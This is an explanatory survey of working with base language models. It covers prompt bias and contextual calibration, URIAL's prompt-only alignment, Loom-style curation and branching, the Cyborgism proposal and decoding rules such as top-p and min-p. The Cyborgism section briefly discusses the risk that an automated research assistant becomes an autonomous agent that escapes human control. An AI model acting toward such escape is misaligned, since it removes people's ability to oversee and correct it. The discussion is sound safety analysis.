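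In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced much of this instability to three biases in GPT-3. It favours answers that occur often in the prompt. When they gave a GPT-3 model four solved fact questions, 50.2% of its answers to new questions repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, though only 24.7% of the correct answers did. It also favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. And it favours words common in its training data. On a set of texts divided evenly among 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

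These biases explain why one example can be worse than none. On the same 14 topics, the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model tended to repeat that example's label.

### Correcting the bias

Zhao and colleagues' correction, which they call contextual calibration, measures how far the prompt leans towards each answer before the model gets a real question. They keep the examples and replace the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". A fair prompt would then give every label the same probability. They adjust the real predictions as follows:

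q = softmax(W p + b), with W = diag(p₀)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here p lists the probabilities of the labels for the real input, scaled to add up to one, and p₀ lists them for the empty input. Multiplying by W divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. The label with the highest value in q is the answer.

In one of their prompts, with one negative and one positive review as examples, the input "N/A" got 61.8% for "Positive" and so 38.2% for "Negative". Suppose that a real review gets 56% for "Positive" and 44% for "Negative". Without calibration the answer is "Positive". With it, the two scores are

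0.56 / 0.618 = 0.91 and 0.44 / 0.382 = 1.15

and the softmax turns these into 0.44 and 0.56, so the answer becomes "Negative". In effect, the threshold for calling a review positive has moved from 50% to 61.8%.

The correction needs only a few extra runs of the model per prompt, and even random letters can serve as the empty input. With four examples in the prompt, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on a news-topic task from 61.0% to 85.9%. It made little difference on film reviews, where the model was already accurate (93.6% to 94.3%), or on completing facts (62.0% to 61.8%).

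Calibration doesn't solve the order problem. Lu and colleagues tried it on the largest GPT-2 with every order of the examples, and found that accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely between orders. Their own method has the model write new labeled inputs in the same format. They discard the labels, run every order of the examples on these inputs, and keep the order whose predictions are spread most evenly over the labels. This improved accuracy by a relative 13% on average. Both fixes work best when the labels are about equally common in the real task. If 95% of a shop's reviews are positive, a prompt biased toward positive labels may be more accurate than a corrected one.

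The order of examples still affects results. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the effects of choosing and ordering examples, and finds that good examples often give weak results in a bad order. It also confirms that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

### Examples that turn a base model into an assistant

Examples can also get a base model to behave like a chatbot. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens called URIAL. The prompt begins by introducing a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, and describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest. Three solved queries follow, about how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and types of renewable energy. The answer to the first is a refusal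 that suggests seeking help. Each answer opens with a greeting, and two include numbered lists. The user's query goes at the end, and the base model writes the next answer.

Lin and colleagues had first measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had a chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 queries, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base version the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat version's token. The base version ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and they clustered near the start of the answer.

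Lin and colleagues argue from this that post-training is largely superficial. The measurement supports them on knowledge, since the base model would also have chosen most of the tokens that carried facts. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because the base model was always given the chat model's answer so far and never had to begin an answer or recover from its own mistakes. A few tokens can also determine the rest of an answer. If one model begins with "I cannot" and the other with "First, you", one may refuse and the other help, even if the two models would assign similar probabilities to most later tokens given the same text so far.

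URIAL did well on Lin and colleagues' own test, in which GPT models scored answers from 1 to 5. A base Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 4.63, against 4.44 for its tuned version. The small base Llama 2 rose from 2.90 with a plain template to 4.33 with URIAL, just below its chat version at 4.47. Style mattered more than relevance, as picking the stored examples most similar to each query gave only 3.72. Using eight URIAL examples instead of three hardly changed the overall score. Lin and colleagues still expect tuning to be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

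### The gap that remains

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Hao Zhao et al., 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10.

| Model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, first turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
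| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL won the first turn only on Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own experiments. It lost the second turn on every model. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model improved greatly but the base model with URIAL didn't, so much of the gap may come from better post-training.

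Some of URIAL's success came from the decoding settings rather than the examples. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, a newer Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

Second-turn answers improved when the examples also had two turns. Adding three such conversations raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 5.31 to 6.43, still well below its tuned version. Adding more single-turn examples improved first answers, but the benefit levelled off at 10 to 30 examples. On second turns, training the model on the same examples worked much better than putting them in the prompt. On first turns, it worked about as well when there were few examples.

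Hao Zhao and colleagues also repeated Min and colleagues' test of wrong answers, with a different result. They gave Llama 3.1 8B six solved queries, but shifted the answers by one, so that each query was paired with the answer to a different query. The model's first-turn score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, below the 6.25 it got with no examples. With the three URIAL examples, however, the model scored 6.83 when shown only the answers, almost as much as the 6.95 it scored with the full pairs.

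Pretraining can explain why the pairing now matters a great deal, so this result need not support the teaching account. The shuffled prompt resembles a document in which nobody answers the question, and pretraining taught the base model to continue a list of irrelevant answers with another one. The result for answers alone suggests that the model mostly picks up the manner of good examples, which it could have learned from any well-written help page.

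### Which account fits which task

The locating account fits better for familiar tasks with meaningful labels, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. The model already associates good reviews with the word "positive", so the examples mainly show it the format. Assistant-style answers are similar, except that each example answer has to match its question, and the examples tried so far haven't been enough for long conversations. When labels are meaningless or reversed, the evidence favours the teaching account, but only for large models.

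A defender of the locating account could reply that the web is full of puzzles, code tables and made-up notations, so the model has only located the task "work out the rule from these cases". That may well be true, but it concedes most of the dispute, since the rule still has to come from the prompt. It is more useful to ask whether the answer depends on information that only the examples contain. If so, a single wrong label can mislead the model. Otherwise, the prompt writer can worry less about the labels and more about whether the examples look like real instances of the task.

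## Choosing among many continuations by hand

Besides improving the prompt, a user can steer a base model by generating several continuations of the same text and keeping the one they like. This is called curation. If they keep more than one and continue each separately, the text splits into alternative versions, which is called branching.

Curation leaves the model's probabilities alone and filters what comes out. Suppose a user draws continuations until one passes some test of their own. The one they end up with follows the distribution

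p(y | x, accepted) = p(y | x) · a(y) / q

Here a(y) is 1 if the user would accept the continuation y and 0 if not, and q is the chance that the user would accept a random continuation of the prompt x. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The user can select for anything that varies between continuations, such as accuracy, tone or the direction of a plot, and unlike a prompt writer, doesn't have to put the criterion into words.

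Curation matters most for long texts, because they are more likely to contain a mistake like the cell phone in the Victorian story, and the mistake can affect more of the text that follows.

### The working loop

Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, gives the fullest account of this method in an appendix to *Cyborgism* (Kees Dupuis and janus, 2023). Janus generates a batch of continuations, picks one, perhaps changes a few words, and generates again, usually within a paragraph. Batches average under five continuations but can exceed 100, depending on how soon a good enough one turns up. Janus can also return to an earlier passage and follow a different continuation from there.

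Suppose a user generates eight openings for the letter to Priya about the tides. Two confuse tides with waves, one is stiff, four are bland, and one asks Priya to picture the Moon tugging on a blanket of water. The user keeps the last one, deletes a sentence that describes the Moon as magnetic, and generates eight continuations of it. Three paragraphs later the letter has drifted to the seasons, so the user goes back to the paragraph before the drift and picks another continuation.

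Janus often writes only half a sentence or a single word by hand, but the largest resulting tree of alternatives was about 10,000 pages long. Its longest single branch was about 300 pages.

The method grew out of frustration with AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was the only public way to use GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. Janus noticed that the first output was usually far worse than what came up after enough retries, but each retry took about 15 seconds and the game had no way to keep alternatives. Janus saved them in linked documents, then in a drawing program, and then built a web app that ran many games at once and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. After getting direct access to GPT-3, janus built Loom, a dedicated tool for generating and choosing among continuations.

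### Text as a tree

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) treats a language model as a generator of a multiverse, in which every prompt leads to many possible futures and a single sample shows only one. The interface it describes therefore stores a text as a tree. Each node holds a passage, its children hold possible next passages, and a path from the root to a leaf is one complete version. One view shows the whole tree, and the other shows a single path as ordinary text.

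The software can also choose where to fork. Reynolds and McDonell propose adaptive branching, which forks the text where it could plausibly go different ways. Forking at fixed intervals, such as every fifty tokens, wastes effort because many points have only one likely continuation. After "As Descartes said, I think, therefore", for example, eight continuations would nearly all begin with "I am".

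The public version of Loom, *loom* by socketteer, lets a user generate any number of children for a node, edit them in place, split a node in two or merge it with its parent. It can also show the alternatives to a token. Another mode plots the possible next tokens as blocks, and clicking a block zooms in on what could follow it, so the user can see the distribution directly instead of guessing at it from a few samples.

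Reynolds and McDonell warn that a user can slide into passive curation, clicking through options without contributing ideas. They recommend a reciprocal workflow, in which the writer's ideas shape the model's text and the text gives the writer new ideas. They tested the interface with only five people, so there is little evidence of how often writers manage this.

### Counting the choices in bits

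Choosing one of n continuations supplies log₂(n) bits of information if each is equally likely to be the one the user wants. A choice among eight supplies 3 bits, so fifteen such choices supply 45. Together they select one of 8¹⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible paths, although the user has read only 120 passages.

A user who picks the best of 8 passages 15 times reads 120 passages and supplies 45 bits of information. Reading the same 120 passages as eight complete texts and picking the best would supply only 3 bits. Going from 8 options to 100 raises each choice from 3 bits to 6.6 but means reading 12.5 times as much. The advantage of choosing often assumes that passages that look good when they appear will add up to a good text. A mystery may need a dull paragraph in chapter one, and a user who judges each paragraph alone might throw it out.

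A prompt also supplies bits of information. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2025) estimates how many bits went into a picture made with the image generator Midjourney. Image prompts are so predictable that Gwern puts them at under half a bit per character, so the prompt of about 40 characters supplied less than 20 bits. Five to ten rounds of choosing among four images also supplied less than 20. Style settings, past ratings and touch-ups brought the total to under 65 bits, compared with under 10 for a careless blog illustration.

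At Gwern's rate, the 45 bits from fifteen choices among eight continuations are equivalent to about 90 characters of prompt. The opening of the letter to Priya is about 190 characters long, so it could hold about twice as much information, and it takes a minute to type.

The measure can mislead badly, though, because it gives only an upper limit. Suppose seven of the eight continuations are visibly broken, and an onlooker could guess the user's pick 90% of the time. If the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the other seven, the choice supplies 0.75 bits, not 3. The user has filtered out broken text but has conveyed almost nothing about what they want. Gwern thinks much of the selecting and repairing on the Midjourney picture was wasted in this way, and that a better image model would have made it unnecessary.

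Near-copies cause a similar problem. If eight continuations say the same thing in slightly different words, picking one still counts as 3 bits, but the text continues in the same direction whichever one the user picks. A model with mode collapse gives the user little to choose between, which is why janus works almost entirely with base models such as davinci and code-davinci-002.

The measure also doesn't account for what each bit changes in the text. Typing one unexpected name can take a story in a direction that thousands of samples would never take, while a choice between "big" and "large" counts as a full bit. Typing is usually the better way to set a new direction, while choosing among continuations works better when the writer wants a quality that is hard to describe.

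### Whose skill is it?

A reader who sees only the finished text can't tell whether it was the model's first attempt or the best of fifty. Sceptics object that curated samples reflect the taste of the person who picked them. Readers of early GPT-3 samples asked for the raw output for this reason.

The statistician Andrew Gelman made the same request of a blogger who had published a piece written with GPT-3's help. The blogger's reply, Inframethodology's *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?*, gives the settings as well as the text. The model was text-davinci-002, which is not a base model, and one setting was "Best of: 18", which makes OpenAI's software generate 18 completions and return the one with the highest probability per token. So even a writer who takes the first text on the screen may be taking one that software has already selected from several, in this case by the model's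 probabilities and not by anyone's judgment.

Researchers can avoid the problem by recording everything. Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) built the CoAuthor dataset from 1,445 writing sessions in which 63 writers worked with four versions of GPT-3. They argue that people's judgments of what these models can do are too subjective, and that large records of actual use would give those judgments a firmer basis.

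The defence of curated samples is that a user can only select what the model produces. In the formula above, a continuation with a probability of zero stays at zero however good the user's taste is, and a tiny probability is nearly as bad. Someone hitting 27 keys at random would type a particular 50-character sentence about once in 2²³⁸ attempts. Early users of GPT-3 estimated that with a good prompt they could keep about one continuation in five, so the quality of the prose came mostly from the model rather than from their selection.

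This defence is right about single passages but weaker for whole texts. If a user finds a fine paragraph among eight, the model probably writes paragraphs that good fairly often. But if the user picks one of eight fifteen times in a row, the unaided model might have produced that exact sequence once in 35 trillion tries. The finished essay shows that the model can write such paragraphs when someone chooses each continuation, but not that it can write such essays alone. People who publish curated text could settle much of the argument by reporting how many continuations they discarded.

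An account from janus shows how hard it is to divide credit between a model and the person choosing among its continuations. During the AI Dungeon period, a character in a GPT-3 story interrupted a fight to describe a "Loom of Time", which people use to prune unwanted branches and weave the rest into one history. Janus steered another character into asking about it, and one of the later branches contained an operating manual for the device. Janus had wanted a tool like that for weeks and concedes that the manual could not have appeared without janus's selection. But janus hadn't planned for a manual, and the model wrote the description.

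### The Cyborgism proposal

Kees Dupuis and janus wanted to use such tools for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. At the time, OpenAI planned to give automated assistants more and more of this research. *Cyborgism* argues that this is dangerous as well as difficult. GPT-3 drifts off its goal, loses track in long documents, doesn't know what is going on in the world and behaves erratically. Fixing all of that to build an automated researcher would produce something much closer to an autonomous agent that could escape human control. A system that only answers questions or follows orders needs most of the same fixes.

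The alternative is to leave the base model as it is and have a person supply the goals, memory and common sense. Variety in the model's output is then useful, though it is a risk in a public chatbot, which has to avoid terrible answers. A researcher who looks through twenty continuations for one new idea cares only about the best one, and more variety makes that one better. The proposal is therefore to build more tools like Loom and train alignment researchers to use them.

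Janus's own experience gives only modest support. Janus used GPT-3 to draft posts from outlines, to criticise ideas in imagined dialogues with known researchers, and to write fake comment sections for drafts. Yet janus says GPT-3 was too weak to be of much direct help with alignment. The benefit was indirect, mainly a better understanding of how these models behave. Janus says, for instance, that heavy users knew by 2020 that a model reasons better when it writes out its steps, about two years before most researchers recognised it. That is believable, since Reynolds and McDonell published similar advice in 2021. But it supports spending time with base models and doesn't show that Loom speeds up research.

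### Risks and objections

Kees Dupuis and janus admit that most of the evidence is anecdotal and that the plan may not work. They also worry that it could work too well, because the easiest way to make a tool more useful is to let it do more by itself, and a builder who keeps doing this ends up with an agent.

Loom could record a preference each time a user picks one continuation out of eight, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings, a similar kind of data. *Cyborgism* warns that people will want to collect such data and automate the human's part. Yet janus's list of future improvements includes training models on interaction data and human feedback, which could encourage the automation that the proposal warns against.

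The authors worry most that ordinary AI researchers would adopt the tools and speed up their own work too. They suggest avoiding public demonstrations, keeping some of the work secret, and abandoning the project if the risk grows too large. They concede that secrecy would probably get harder as the tools got better.

Several commenters on the post also doubted the claim that the human is the only one steering. A person who picks from eight options still depends on which eight turn up, and after hours of this their own thinking may shift towards the model's. Another objection was that curation limits the speedup. If a model instantly does a share s of the work, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − s) times faster, which is twice as fast for half the work and ten times for 90%. Curation keeps a human reading at every step, so s stays low. One commenter doubted that the approach would speed up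 research by even 50%. This is a strong objection to Cyborgism as a way of doing more research, though it matters less if the aim is ideas nobody would otherwise have had.

A commenter who had done something similar also warned that they had lost sleep and been hurt by what the characters said. Janus agreed that the practice can be addictive and disturbing, and thought that only psychologically resilient people should take it up. In janus's experience, seeing many continuations at once helps, because a cruel remark is harder to take to heart when it appears beside seven other remarks.

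### Tools and users in 2025 and 2026

People in AI safety took up the idea quickly. In *The Compleat Cybornaut*, ukc10014 (2023) reports that people in two training programmes for safety researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, were working on it that year. Posts on LessWrong were still linking to *Cyborgism* in April 2026, but Kees Dupuis has moved on to related work. He describes building tools for AI-assisted group discussion at Mosaic Labs, which he co-founded.

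Loom has a small following. SourcePulse's *loom by socketteer* showed 1,347 GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks, for the original in May 2026. Another developer rebuilt it as a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian. The plugin's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *loom(sidian)*, says it is meant for exploring base models. Obsidian Stats counted 5,970 downloads of the plugin in the same month. Neither figure measures how many people still use the tools.

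Others have applied the tree to chat models. An app also called *Loom* looks like a messaging program but lets the user branch a conversation at any point, and it credits Reynolds and McDonell with the idea. A chat model's replies often vary less than a base model's, so each choice tends to matter less. The original Loom's documentation now explains how to connect it to a base model running on the user's own computer, using the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 as an example.

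## Sampling from a base model: degeneration, temperature and truncation

A person who curates a model's output chooses among finished passages, but software chose every token in them. Base models write very badly when the software always takes the most probable token. GPT-2 also wrote badly when the software sampled at random from the full probability distribution. Most rules in use today fall somewhere between these two policies.

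### Why the most probable text is bad text

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial texts, perhaps 16, tries likely next tokens for each, and carries forward the 16 results with the highest overall probability. Both methods search for the most probable text, and both produce output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) calls degeneration.

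"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" compares decoding methods on GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. The model was given the openings of web pages it had not seen in training, at most 40 tokens each, and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. In one example, the prompt was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search began a sentence about a published study, reached the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, and kept repeating it.

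"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Under GPT-2 Large, human text had a perplexity of 12.38, greedy text 1.50 and beam search text 1.48, so the model predicted its own output much better than human text. The paper also counted passages that ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row. These made up 0.28% of human passages, 73.66% of greedy passages and 28.94% of beam search passages.

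The beam search figure makes the method look better than it is, because wider beams looped less mainly by producing shorter texts. With 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 tended to stop right after the prompt. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so a very short text is often the most probable.

A more thorough search wouldn't solve this, because the model gives the loops a higher probability than human prose. A biased coin shows how that can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Typical sequences have about 60 heads and 40 tails, because there are far more ways to arrange them. Similarly, the most probable text would be atypical even if the model were perfect.

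Holtzman and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people try not to state the obvious and so keep choosing less predictable, more informative words. If so, training larger models on the same next-token objective won't remove the problem. They present this as a conjecture and don't test it.

Searching for the most probable text still makes sense when the prompt leaves little freedom. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) gives translation and question answering as examples. Holtzman and colleagues note that other researchers have seen similar trouble with very wide beams even on such tasks.

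### Why repetition feeds itself

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how a loop grows. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, in which only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one directly before. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability the model assigned to every token in every copy. With "I love oranges", for example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

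In all three collections, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The probabilities kept rising with each further copy and then levelled off. Even random strings showed the effect, but it was strongest for sentences to which the model had assigned a high probability from the start. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so it tends to start loops as well as get stuck in them.

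Xu and colleagues think the model has learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier in the text. They measured probabilities and didn't look inside the network, so this mechanism is a guess. It's a reasonable one because copying is often right, as when a long article repeats the names of people and places. Holtzman and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-2, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

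Random sampling can break a repetition loop. Suppose a model is repeating a 20-token sentence and gives each token in it a probability of 0.95. The chance of repeating the whole sentence again is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so each pass has a 64% chance of ending the loop. If the probability of each token rises to 0.99, that chance falls to 18%.

Some sampling rules prevent this escape from a loop. A rule that keeps only the top 95% of the probability will keep a single token whenever that token has a probability of 0.95 or more, and from then on decoding is greedy. Consistent with this, Holtzman and colleagues also found that every sampling method they tried began to loop when they set it too strictly.

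Training can also reduce looping. Xu and colleagues trained a model on artificial loops, penalising it unless the probability of each repeated token fell from one copy to the next. The model then looped less and predicted ordinary text as well as before. But this changes the model's parameters, so it doesn't help someone who wants to use a base model as it is.

### Why drawing from the whole list also fails

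Drawing from the model's full next-token distribution is called pure or ancestral sampling. It rarely produces loops (the rate was 0.22% in Holtzman and colleagues' test), but the text drifts into nonsense. Given the story about unicorns, GPT-2 Large wrote about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that say "Lunch, marge." Given one about stranded whales, it invented an animal called the "umidauda".

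The perplexity of this text was 22.73, nearly double that of human text. If the model had learned the distribution of human writing exactly, text sampled from it would be about as predictable as human text. The gap therefore comes from errors in the model's probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues attribute it to the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very small probability. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so even an absurd one can be sampled.

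Each token that makes no sense is unlikely, but there are many chances to draw one in a long text. If such tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 200-token passage has only a 13% chance of containing none of them.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give a theoretical reason for cutting off the tail. They prove that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero. The threshold must be high enough for the guarantee to hold, but a high threshold also discards good tokens. The figures above come from GPT-2 Large alone, and better models may need less cutting.

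### The rules

Temperature reshapes the whole distribution and removes nothing:

p′(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

Temperature sampling divides every logit by the temperature, T, before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favours the likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Truncation sampling removes some tokens and then divides the probabilities of the rest by their sum, so that they add up to one again. The methods differ in which set V of tokens they keep:

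- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens for which Σ p(i) ≥ P. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it, and P is usually 0.9 or 0.95.
- Locally typical sampling first computes the entropy of the distribution, H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), which is the average surprise of the next token. It ranks tokens by |−log p(i) − H|, the distance between a token's own surprise and that average, and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen share τ.
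- Min-p sampling keeps every token for which p(i) ≥ m · p_max, where p_max is the probability of the top token. The usual m is between 0.05 and 0.1.

The table shows each rule applied to five tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The last column shows the same rules applied to a flat distribution, in which 100 tokens each have a probability of 0.01. Something roughly like this might happen where a story needs a new character's name.

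| Rule | Setting | The five probabilities afterwards | Tokens kept from the flat 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | T = 0.5 | 0.769, 0.123, 0.069, 0.031, 0.008 | 100 |
| Temperature | T = 2 | 0.340, 0.215, 0.186, 0.152, 0.107 | 100 |
| Top-k | k = 3 | 0.588, 0.235, 0.176, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Top-p | P = 0.9 | 0.526, 0.211, 0.158, 0.105, 0 | 90 |
| Locally typical | τ = 0.9 | 0.526, 0.211, 0.158, 0.105, 0 | 90 |
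| Locally typical | τ = 0.3 | 0, 0.571, 0.429, 0, 0 | 30 |
| Min-p | m = 0.1 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 100 |

Top-k is the crudest rule because it always keeps the same number of tokens. Keeping three is sensible when there are five candidates, but when 100 names are equally likely, it discards 97 that are as good as the three it keeps. A larger k fixes this but lets in nonsense where only two or three tokens make sense. Top-p adapts to the shape of the distribution, but with p = 0.9 it still drops ten of the 100 names. Min-p keeps them all because it compares each token's probability with that of the most likely token instead of using a running total.

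Locally typical sampling can remove the most probable token. The five-token distribution has an entropy, or average surprise, of 1.33, measured with natural logarithms. The top token's surprise is 0.69, which is 0.64 below that average, while the tokens with probabilities 0.20 and 0.15 are 0.28 and 0.56 above it. With τ = 0.3, the rule keeps those two and drops the top token. *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) describes the aim as excluding tokens that are too predictable as well as those that are too surprising.

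Min-p keeps few tokens when the model gives one token a high probability. If the top five tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%, top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p at 0.1 sets its threshold at 8% and keeps only the first.

Users often combine temperature with truncation, and the order matters. On the five tokens, top-p at 0.9 removes the last one, and applying a temperature of 2 afterwards doesn't restore it. With the temperature applied first, the probabilities of the top four tokens add up to only 0.893, so top-p keeps all five. Two programs with the same settings can therefore sample from different distributions.

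### How the rules did on GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues also scored each method with HUSE, which combines human ratings with the model's probabilities. A classifier uses only those two numbers to distinguish human passages from generated ones, and the score rises with its error rate. They collected 20 ratings for each of 200 passages per method.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
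|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p, P = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Top-k with k = 40 and a temperature of 0.7, a common choice at the time, produced text that was far too predictable and looped about 30 times as often as human writing. Top-p performed best overall, but only slightly better than top-k with k = 640. Holtzman and colleagues' better argument for top-p is that no single k suits every position in a text.

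Truncation gives most tokens a probability of exactly zero, which at first pushed the HUSE scores for top-k and top-p close to zero even though people liked the text. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed 10% of the original distribution back in when they generated the passages for this test, so the 0.97 is for that mixture, not for top-p as people use it.

### The dispute over min-p

Temperature, top-k and top-p became standard settings, and some text games let players adjust them. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) argued that min-p was better than all three. A high temperature makes text more varied, but it also makes unlikely tokens more probable, and they claimed that min-p keeps the variety without the nonsense. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, which selected it for an oral presentation.

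One example in the min-p paper is a sentence about rainbows that stops at "the refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% as the next word. At a temperature of 3 this falls to 34.4%, and top-p still allows "water", "a" and "moisture". Min-p keeps only "light" (80.9%) and "sunlight".

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model Mistral 7B solved 18.42% with min-p and 0.68% with top-p at a temperature of 1.5. At 1.0, min-p led by 30.86% to 27.67%, and at 0.7 top-p was slightly ahead. But greedy decoding solved 39.35%, more than any method in that comparison, which covered temperatures from 0.7 upwards. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, min-p scored 24.55% at a temperature of 3 and top-p scored 0.46%. The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. At that temperature top-p produced almost no usable answers, while min-p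 still produced them but was only about as accurate as guessing.

They also asked people to rate stories for quality and diversity from 1 to 10, and ran a second study after complaints about the first. The table gives the quality ratings at the more permissive settings, which are meant to show min-p's advantage.

| Study and temperature | Pure sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 1.0 | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
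| First study, 2.0 | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 |
| First study, 3.0 | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 |
| Second study, 1.0 | 7.20 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| Second study, 2.0 | 1.30 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| Second study, 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

The studies differ so much at high temperatures mostly because their software applied temperature and truncation in different orders. Nguyen and colleagues found that the software in the first study truncated first, so raising the temperature could not add tokens to the set being sampled. The software in the second study applied temperature first.

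Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reexamined all this evidence. The original account of the first study had left out the ratings for pure sampling, a third of all the scores, without mentioning it. Nguyen and colleagues had claimed that min-p scored higher in all settings, but their statistical test pooled the settings, including top-p at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and had diversity scores around 2. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests on the permissive settings, min-p was significantly better in 5. Running many tests makes false positives more likely, and after a correction for this only one result remained, for quality against pure sampling at a temperature of 3. They also found from the raters' written comments that more people had preferred pure sampling than min-p.

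Min-p was slightly ahead in all 12 comparisons, but these weren't independent evidence, because the same 53 or so people rated the same few min-p stories each time. Every rater saw the same three stories for each setting, so the tests can show that people liked those stories better, but not that min-p would usually write better ones. The raters also missed a lot of errors. Nguyen and colleagues admit that a passage containing "water cascader down massive cavern" got 7 or 8 out of 10.

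The second study is more careful and shows a real effect. At a temperature of 2, text from pure sampling and from top-p at 0.95 became incoherent, while text from min-p at 0.05 remained readable. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p sometimes helps at high temperatures, but they note that it scores lower there than at ordinary ones. At a temperature of 1, the ratings are almost the same under every rule. Top-p could also work at a temperature of 2 with a stricter threshold, scoring 7.37 at 0.9, against 7.50 for min-p at 0.1.

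Schaeffer and colleagues also ran GSM8K on base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models, with 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. When each rule had the same number of settings to try, their best scores were nearly indistinguishable. When the test was rerun with a different prompt format, min-p beat the other rules on 2 of 12 models.

The third kind of evidence came from a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compared pieces of creative writing. The min-p paper reported a win rate of 52.01% for min-p at a temperature of 1 and 50.07% for top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each method also had a second score, 50.14% for min-p and 50.43% for top-p, so the paper had used the higher score for min-p and the lower one for top-p. The margin of error, about 3.7 points, was also larger than the reported gap. Min-p's best result, 56.54% at a temperature of 1.5, fell to 52.86%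 when the test was rerun with the same settings and a different random seed.

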